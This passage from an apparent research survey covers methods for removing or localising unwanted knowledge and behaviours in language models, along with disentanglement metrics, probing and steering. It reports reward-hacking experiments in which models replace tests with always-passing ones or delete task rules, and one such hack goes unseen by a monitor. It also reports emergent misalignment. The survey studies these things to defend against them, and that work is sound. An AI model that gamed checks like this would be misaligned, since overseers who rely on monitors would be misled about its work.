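| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, a post-hoc method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, and it used a fifth of the training computation that filtering needed for five combinations of topics. Several modules also worked together, although they had never all been on at once during training. Switching each of the four modules on or off therefore gives 16 possible versions of the model.

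Both GRAM and filtering removed topics more completely as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Small models gain most of their skill on any topic from general language, which removal doesn't affect, whereas larger models learn more that is specific to the topic. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the topic it kept didn't fit the trend.

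With complete labels, Roland and colleagues did about as well without routing, by training on general data alone and then adding a small adapter, a set of extra trainable weights, for each topic. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on together, and they handled missing labels badly. GRAM, which doesn't use adapters, did better in both cases. With labels on only half the data, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both the adapters and filtering.

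### Routing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward has loopholes, the model may learn reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend. A developer can add a monitor that detects and penalises hacks, but the model may then learn hacks the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to route gradients and leave the reward unchanged. Their method, GRAFT, adds a retain adapter and a forget adapter to a frozen model. Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and all other answers update both. Some batches come from a separate "anchor" task with no loopholes and train only the retain adapter. The developer deletes the forget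 adapter at the end.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target value and return both its solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number is used once, or by solving an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind.

With a penalty on flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of its answers during training, but deleting the forget adapter reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero. The final model solved problems honestly about 16 percentage points more often than the starting model. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on all the data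 and then deleted one, cheating remained at about 22 per cent, so deleting an adapter was not enough without the routing.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then told each model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks. Without this instruction, most of the models cheated on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They ran each method once.

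Absorption may not be the main reason for these results. In the number task, the model found the detectable hack early and had little to gain from exploring others, so undetected hacks hardly occurred in training. The forget adapter may also have made all hacks likely, which left the retain adapter little to learn from them. In preliminary tests on small tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had seen, and they describe their own evidence for absorption as weak.

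GRAFT can also remove useful skills, because honest answers update both adapters and some of the skill they teach may end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, GRAFT left the fewest hacks but often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Without anchor batches, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six environments.

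### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM must be used from the start of training, but most developers begin with a model that already contains the unwanted knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method intended to move this knowledge after pretraining. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few blocks of neurons, called experts, to process each token.

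REX first adds new experts to each layer by copying existing ones. It chooses which to copy by scoring each expert on how often the router selects it for hazardous text, minus how often the router selects it for general text. An expert that handles 30 per cent of hazardous tokens and 28 per cent of general ones scores 0.02, because it is useful for both kinds of text. One that handles 12 per cent of hazardous tokens and 2 per cent of general ones scores 0.10, which makes it a better candidate. REX also scales down the original of each copied expert so that the original competes less with its copy.

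Training then continues on both hazardous and general text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. General text updates only the original experts and the router, and the new experts are unavailable. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. Jin and colleagues expect the original experts' hazardous knowledge to fade because those experts no longer train on hazardous text.

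On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention, which REX doesn't train. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a light version of RMU after the deletion, so the final model's low scores are not due to relocation alone.

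REX differed most clearly from other methods in later training. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent with REX. With the best of nine unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2. But REX reattaches the new experts for this fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, so any hazardous knowledge that returns can be stored in them and removed. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can continue training safely, but it is weaker evidence about an outsider who fine-tunes the released model, which lacks those experts.

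### Labels, overlap and mixing inside a module

All these routing methods require labels for at least some of the data. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but the labelled examples must be similar enough to the unlabelled ones to use the same features. GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. The developer also has to choose how many neurons to designate and how strongly to mask, and Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to such choices.

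No choice of mask can fully separate abilities that rely on the same knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Storing that biology in the core leaves part of the dangerous ability there after the module is deleted, whereas storing it in the module means that deletion harms legitimate uses. The story models are a harmless example of the first outcome. Even the filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.78 on topics excluded from its training data, because it could learn most of what it needed to predict those stories from other stories.

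Deletion also doesn't stop a model from learning the topic again. Roland and colleagues tested their 800-million-parameter model against an attacker with about half a million tokens per topic, and expect that more tokens would restore some of the ability, even in models trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues add that a user could put the missing information in the prompt.

Routing separates a module from the rest of the network, but it does not separate the features within the module from each other. In the digit autoencoder, the digits from 5 to 9 share the same 16 numbers and the same mask, so only the extra activation penalty discourages mixing their features. A virology module could mix knowledge of vaccines with knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, and a developer would then have to remove both or keep both. Separating them would require finer labels or a way to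 select components of an example's gradient by their meaning.

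## How separation is tested, from correlation scores to interventions

After gradient routing, a developer can delete a module and check whether the loss rises more on one topic than on the others. Features that share a layer need a finer test. A developer can score how closely each unit matches a known property, train probes to look for a property where it shouldn't be, or change one feature and measure the effect on the others. Scoring is the easiest of these tests to run, but a high score is weak evidence that a user can change one feature without affecting the others.

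### Scores for data with known factors

Three scores from 2016 to 2018 are still common for data with known factors, such as the colour and shape of each object.

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen and colleagues' work on β-TCVAE. For each factor, one finds the two units that carry the most information about it:

MIG = average over factors of (I_best − I_second) / H

Here I is the mutual information between a unit and the factor, and H is the factor's entropy. MIG is 1 if each factor has one unit that determines it and no other unit carries information about it.

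DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, consists of three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a model to predict each factor from all the units and records how important each unit is to each prediction. If pᵢⱼ is the share of unit i's importance that belongs to factor j, the disentanglement of that unit is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. With two factors, a unit that has 90 per cent of its importance for tone and 10 per cent for tense scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to the units that share a factor, so it is low when many units each hold a part of it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

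The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between factors and units, with each factor paired with a unit to make that average as high as possible. If a layer mixes two independent factors of equal variance into h₁ = s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₁ − s₂, its MCC is 0.71, so a score far above zero doesn't rule out complete mixing.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, give an example in which MIG moves the wrong way. The images show squares and circles, each blue or yellow, in equal numbers. Unit 1 outputs 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy. Unit 2 is pure noise in network A, but in network B it predicts shape with 70 per cent accuracy. The information in bits is then as follows:

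| Network and factor | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, colour | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| A, shape | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B, colour | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B, shape | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Each factor has an entropy of one bit, so MIG is 0.19 for A and 0.13 for B. But B is closer to having one unit for each factor, since its second unit has begun to learn shape. MIG is lower for B because unit 1 can count as the best unit for both factors. Mahon and colleagues instead assign a different unit to each factor and measure how well that unit alone predicts it, on a scale where guessing scores 0. This gives 0.25 for A and 0.45 for B.

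### Why the scores disagree

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extension of the study of 12,000 models, compared how different scores rank the same networks. Only two pairs agreed well: MIG with DCI disentanglement, and the β-VAE score with the FactorVAE score. The scores in each pair may still measure different properties. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) found that scores derived from a single logical definition can still rank imperfect representations differently.

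MIG and DCI disentanglement can rank the same two representations in opposite orders. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes a representation with two adjustable amounts of information, a and b, for which MIG is |a − b| and DCI disentanglement is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, MIG is 0.09 and DCI is 0.91. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.15, MIG rises to 0.15 but DCI falls to 0.67. The rankings differ because MIG depends on the size of the difference between a and b, while DCI depends on their proportion. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores are perfect for any a and b.

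*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores on artificial encoders that mixed the factors by known amounts. Correlated factors inflated MCC. For example, if h₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, MCC is 0.89 when tone and tense are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. DCI was instead too low, falling almost to zero for moderately mixed encoders. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) avoids some of the distortion from correlated factors by training on correlated data and computing the scores on uncorrelated data.

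The number of units also affects the scores. MCC was still 1 when an encoder kept only one of ten factors, because the score covers only the factors that have a matching unit. For one kind of linear mixing, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of units per factor went from 1.5 to 10. With half as many units as samples, random noise had an MCC of 0.83, because when there are enough units and few samples, some units will match a factor by chance. This matters for language models, where a layer may have 4,096 activations and a researcher only a few hundred labelled sentences. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size.

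The most robust measure in their tests was R², the share of each factor's variance that a linear probe explains. But R² is 1 for both the tidy and the mixed two-neuron layers, so it can't show whether the features have their own units.

Scores that examine one unit at a time, like the leakage score CTL, miss information that units carry only in combination. Mahon and colleagues detect this information with a "neuron knockout", in which they remove the unit assigned to a factor and train a new network to predict the factor from all the remaining units. In β-VAEs trained on images of coloured 3D shapes, networks given all the units predicted the factors with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Removing the assigned unit lowered this by only 8 percentage points, so almost everything that unit was supposed to hold was also available from the others.

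### Control tasks for probes

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property it is meant to find. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. The probe could learn the grammatical features that the model computes, or it could recognise each word and memorise its usual part of speech. Testing on new sentences doesn't distinguish the two, because most of their words also occur in the training data.

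*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. The control task assigns each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

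| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real labels, but the large probe could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one comes out ahead. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because words are easier to recognise there.

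That explanation also points to a weakness of the method, because accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting a language model scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always measures the probe's capacity.

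A control should reproduce any shortcut available in the experiment. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

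The right probe also depends on the claim. Showing that a layer represents tense in a simple form requires a selective probe, which in practice usually means a small one. Showing that a neuron reserved for tone holds no information about tense requires the strongest probe available, because a weak one may miss information that later layers can use. Neither probe shows what later layers do with the information.

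### Changing one feature and measuring the rest

To test for separate control, a researcher ablates or steers one feature at a time and measures every concept. The results form a cross-effect matrix. Here is an illustrative one for tone and tense:

| Feature changed | Effect on tone | Effect on tense |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Tense | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The intended effects are on the diagonal and the side effects are off it. The ratio of side effects to intended effects is 0.6/2.0 = 0.30 for the tone feature, 0.5/1.8 = 0.28 for the tense feature, and (0.6 + 0.5)/(2.0 + 1.8) = 0.29 for the whole matrix. A perfectly separated pair would score zero. The calculation uses absolute values so that side effects of +0.6 and −0.6 don't cancel.

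One can also read the matrix by column. Editing tense changes tone by 0.5, a quarter as much as editing tone does, while editing tone changes tense by 0.6, a third as much as editing tense does. A user who needs tense to stay fixed would therefore care more about the second column, which shows the changes in tense, than about the overall ratio.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues define two similar ratios, but with the intended effect as the numerator. Selectivity divides a feature's intended effect by the sum of its effects on unrelated concepts, which gives 3.3 for the tone feature above. Concept independence divides the same effect by the sum of other features' effects on that concept, which gives 4.0 for tone. Higher values are better for both.

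### Features that score well but don't steer cleanly

In a December 2025 study, Mueller and colleagues applied correlation scores and steering to the same features. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations.

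The grammar also let the team control which concepts occurred together. In the main experiments, they added positive science sentences to the autoencoders' training data until the correlation between "positive" and "science" reached a chosen value, from 0.1 to 1. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation, so an autoencoder that merged the two concepts would score poorly on them.

The autoencoders did well on the correlation scores in most respects. DCI disentanglement and informativeness were high, meaning that most features predicted only one concept and that probes could recover every concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and probes generally needed about ten of them to reach their full performance. Linear probes trained on labels had higher MCCs than the autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Sparse shift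 autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady MCC even at a correlation of 1.

From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept enough, but would not affect other concepts. They took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed. Steering raised the intended concept but also changed many others.

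| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Even the best mean selectivity in the table is below 1, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Higher correlations in the training data did not consistently lower selectivity. A few individual features were more selective, with a maximum of 1.29.

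These numbers are much lower than the 3.3 in the two-concept example, partly because each is based on a sum of more side effects. The four concepts have 11 values in total, so each sum covers seven to nine unrelated ones. A selectivity of 0.5 then means that the average side effect is about a quarter of the intended effect, close to the ratio of 0.30 in the example. Selectivity is comparable between studies only if they measure the same number of concepts.

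The feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that controls it, so a repeat of the experiment used features chosen by their estimated influence on the final probes. These features had larger effects but were slightly less selective. Interference between features doesn't explain the side effects either, because the features' combined effect was the sum of their individual effects.

The study's limits probably affect the size of the side effects more than whether they exist. The sentences come from a grammar and cover only four concepts. The final-layer probes stand in for the model's actual output, and setting a feature to five times its maximum may push activations outside their normal range.

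These methods are applied post hoc to frozen models, whereas training could also change the later layers so that each uses only the feature it should. But the study does show that high disentanglement scores, non-overlapping feature directions and additive effects can all occur alongside widespread side effects, so these common arguments don't establish that training has separated the features. This matters most for methods that penalise correlations or overlaps directly, because their training improves what these scores measure. Interchange intervention training is closer to the goal, since its loss depends on how the output responds to an intervention.

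### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a much larger matrix for three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It covers 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal. The team steered each behaviour at five strengths, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Each entry is the average slope of one behaviour's score as the steering of another increases.

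Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, in which answers become either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. In answers without steering, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10 per cent, so steering created much of the connection between behaviours.

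Among pairs of steering directions where each significantly affected the other's trait, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions can't predict this difference because it is the same whichever direction is used for steering. Measures based on that angle explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. A small overlap with the refusal direction also didn't indicate that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

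Some side effects, however, follow from the behaviour itself. Making an answer more concise, for example, almost always means explaining something in less depth. Interpreting a cross-effect matrix therefore requires a standard for which effects are acceptable, and this is easier to set for tone and tense than for concision and depth.

A matrix with few side effects can also be misleading if the intended effects, which are on the diagonal, are missing. They have to be large as well as larger than the rest. In *SharedSAE* (2026), features for broad topics such as geology could steer a model's text, but features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, could not at any strength. A token feature like this would show no side effects because it had no effect at all. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found an intermediate case.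 On texts about a narrower mathematical concept, steering towards a broader one moved the broader concept more than most others, but it ranked only 17th to 48th out of 136 concepts.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The position paper on causality by Joshi and colleagues, also from February 2026, sorts interpretability claims into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular input. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Applied to separated features, this gives the following:

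| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A high MCC or DCI score, or an accurate probe | This unit predicts tone | The model uses this unit for tone |
| Steering or ablating the unit changes tone | Changing this unit changes tone on average, on the inputs tested | This is the only mechanism for tone, or it works the same way on new kinds of text |
| Replacing the unit's activation on one input changes the output | A different activation would have changed the output for this input | The same holds for other inputs |

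A claim of separation also implies that changing the unit leaves everything else unchanged. Interventions can support this only for the concepts that researchers measured.

The degree of separation needed depends on the use. According to the position paper, a binary classifier needs only features that a linear map can recover, so even a rotated mixture is enough. Steering may need related concepts to share a block that is separate from the rest, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires each element to be separate.

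In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half used language that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. A typical example is a probing result reported as "the model encodes X". The estimate is rough because language models did the annotation. When seven of them classified the same claims independently, the share they flagged ranged from 34 to 66 per cent.

### A minimum set of checks

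Five checks would catch most of the errors described above, and each can fail when the others succeed.

Testing on held-out combinations shows whether a network has learned features separately or only in the combinations it has seen. Mahon and colleagues left certain combinations of shape and size out of training, then trained a classifier on the encodings and tested it on the missing combinations. With β-VAEs on the coloured 3D shapes, the classifier identified both features correctly in 15 per cent of cases after adjusting for chance, compared with almost 100 per cent for a random split of the same images. With a method trained on full labels, accuracy fell from 100 per cent on the random split to zero on the missing combinations. The classifier might itself have learned that the missing combinations don't occur, but a linear classifier, which is too simple to learn this easily, generally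 did even worse. Across three data sets, success on new combinations had a correlation of 0.57 with MIG and 0.85 with the single-unit accuracy score. On the 3D shapes alone, where the networks did best, the two correlations were much closer (0.80 and 0.85).

Probes for unwanted information have to be newly trained on the finished network. Elazar and Goldberg found that the adversary used during training is not a sufficient test. Running the same probe on random activations shows how much of its accuracy comes from the number of units. For models with named concepts, leakage scores also test for unwanted information.

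The cross-effect matrix should cover every concept that is supposed to stay fixed, each tested on inputs where a change in it could appear. A prompt about booking a flight may not show how steering affects the refusal of dangerous requests. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, from coding problems to borderline harmful requests. They also limited the steering strength for each behaviour, because steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, which changes every score at once.

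Testing a method requires several training seeds because one good run may be luck, as it often was in the study of 12,000 models. In Mahon and colleagues' experiments, one method averaged 44 per cent single-unit accuracy on the 3D shapes, with a spread of 25 points over five runs. A developer who plans to train only one large model needs to know how badly a poor run typically performs.

Finally, the comparison needs a baseline with equal task performance. A network that has lost all information about tense will pass any test for unwanted tense information, and a weaker network may have smaller circuits just because it does less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, show how to set up such a comparison. They placed a sparse autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and penalised overlap between its feature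 directions:

λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ)²

Miller and colleagues then fixed these directions and fine-tuned the language model around them. The baseline went through the same steps without the penalty (λ = 0), and all versions had similar accuracy on school mathematics problems. To test separation, the team replaced the features for first names with other features. In one example, replacing "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua" produced a solution about Aquaman with the same correct answer, 624. The team reports that a stronger penalty made such changes more isolated. Because the baseline had the same fine-tuning and similar accuracy, the penalty is the likely cause. But the swaps tested only names and mathematical reasoning, so they can't show whether tone or tense changed too.

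## Interpretability tools inside the training loop, 2025 to 2026

Researchers mostly use probes and steering directions to study finished networks, but developers can also use them during training. A developer can find the direction for an unwanted trait, such as excessive agreement with the user, and fine-tune the model so that it is less likely to learn the trait. In several experiments this has worked with little loss of other abilities. The practice is controversial because training against a tool may make that tool useless for checking the model afterwards.

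### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted direction from the activations while a model learns a new task. Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and h the activations at some layer. On every forward pass, CAFT replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The backward pass applies the same projection to the gradient, as Riché, Tan and colleagues note in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). Later layers therefore can't learn to use v, and earlier layers get no gradient signal for writing along it. The ablation stops when training ends.

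A common test is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who ablated a direction for a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Ablating a random direction left the rate at 4.4 per cent. Those runs trained only a small adapter. When they updated all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, the same ablation reduced misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent.

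Other tests of CAFT have been less favourable. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a bias towards that topic in a model's activations, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether CAFT could prevent this. CAFT reduced the bias modestly, but a substantial part remained in every model. Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments, each with one trait to learn and another to avoid. In one, the training data contained dangerous advice in French about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, although the confidence intervals were wide.

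### Supplying the unwanted trait

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

1. Have a model answer a set of questions with instructions to show the trait, and again with instructions to show its opposite.
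2. Use another language model to discard answers that don't fit the instructions.
3. Average the activations over each set of answers, and subtract the second average from the first to get the persona vector v.
4. During fine-tuning, replace h with h + εv at one layer, where ε sets the strength.
5. Leave the vector out when using the finished model.

Pushing a model towards a trait during training can keep it from acquiring that trait, as a simplified example with a single number shows. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of 3 along v. The model's own activation a starts at 0, steering adds ε, and the loss is ½(a + ε − 3)². Without steering, gradient descent raises a to 3 and the model acquires the trait. With ε = 3, the loss is already zero, so a stays at 0. With ε = 4, steering adds too much, so training lowers a to −1 and the finished model has less of the trait than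 it started with.

The same arithmetic predicts that steering away from a trait during training will backfire, since ε = −1 raises *a* to 4. Drake and Eberstadt observed this in one experiment, where steering away from the misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. Steering along a random direction lowered it.

Grant and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on malicious advice. Another language model scored the answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. After training on the most extreme data, the score was 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, it was 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it. Steering with a random vector of the same length did almost nothing to lower the score. When a model that was already "evil" was trained further on the extreme data, its score was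 61 points lower with steering than without.

Stronger steering lowered the score further, to 2.8 at ε = 9, but it can also block things the model should learn. Grant and colleagues repeated the training with every malicious answer in capital letters, a harmless trait. Without steering, 99.4 per cent of the model's text was in capitals, compared with 50.8 per cent when steering was at a moderate strength (ε = 2). The method also barely worked for some traits. On the same model, it reduced the score for hallucination (stating invented facts) only from 99.3 to 86.0.

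Persona vectors, like the steering directions that Ong and colleagues studied, can change more than their own trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data with hallucinations and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Hallucination at the strongest steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at the strongest steering |
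|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so testing ability alone would not have revealed the change. Refusals improved, but part of the improvement probably just reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which had weakened them. Steering against sycophancy (excessive agreement) had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. On Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test and fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent on another. Each figure comes from a single run.

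Riché and colleagues replace the vector with an "inoculation adapter", a small set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted trait. The developer freezes this adapter while a second one learns the task, then discards it. Inoculation adapters had the best average trade-offs in the nine experiments, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

### Choosing what to learn from an example

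Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more general approach called intentional design. The aim is to split what a training example would teach into parts with readable labels, then choose which parts the model learns. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

In the essay's example, a model trains on text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would improve its maths and also teach it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates these effects with a sparse autoencoder. If fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ its activation on a token and g the gradient there, the feature's score is

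cᵢ = average over tokens of aᵢ(fᵢ · g)

A token with a feature activation of 2 and an inner product of −0.3 contributes −0.6. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative score means an example pushes the model to use the feature more. Besides maths and pirate speech, the example strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So". A developer could accept the maths and reject the rest, or use the text to make the model talk less like a pirate. Goodfire suggests that a language model with a set of written principles could eventually make these choices for every example.

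Goodfire reports that simply deleting an unwanted part from the gradient fails. The training data still favor pirate speech, so the model learns it another way. Grant and colleagues found the same with malicious advice. Deleting the gradient's component along the "evil" vector left the score at 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing the component to point away from the trait reduced the score to 0.5, but the model's answers became incoherent when this continued for more than one pass through the data.

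Failures like these motivated Goodfire's principle of "not fighting backprop" (the standard procedure for computing gradients). Preventative steering works with gradient descent instead. When Grant and colleagues added the "evil" vector at moderate strength, training initially pushed the activations away from the trait, even though the loss on the malicious data rose. Goodfire names preventative steering as an inspiration, along with CAFT and gradient routing. The company acknowledges that its techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours.

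### Reducing hallucinations with a frozen copy

Goodfire's main demonstration was an attempt to make the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT correct its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check claims with web searches. They then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations, which is much cheaper. Training worked as follows:

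1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response. A further probe uses the copy's activations to estimate whether the response fixes the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high estimates more likely. The reward also depends on whether the response is legible and on topic.

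The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. It also generated 32 candidate responses for each suspicious claim and used the probes to choose among them. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from repairing claims, and 35 came indirectly, because the model made fewer errors in the rest of its answer once the text contained corrections. When Prasad and colleagues kept the corrections out of the text, the total reduction was 31 per cent. The untrained model did about as well with the same monitoring and with corrections in the text, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on training.

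Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, and the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more reticent. Selecting responses with the reward probes worked equally well whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the copy's, though the team checked this with only one seed. The team used Gemini for both the training labels and the final evaluation, which it supplemented with manual checks.

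### The case against training on interpretability tools

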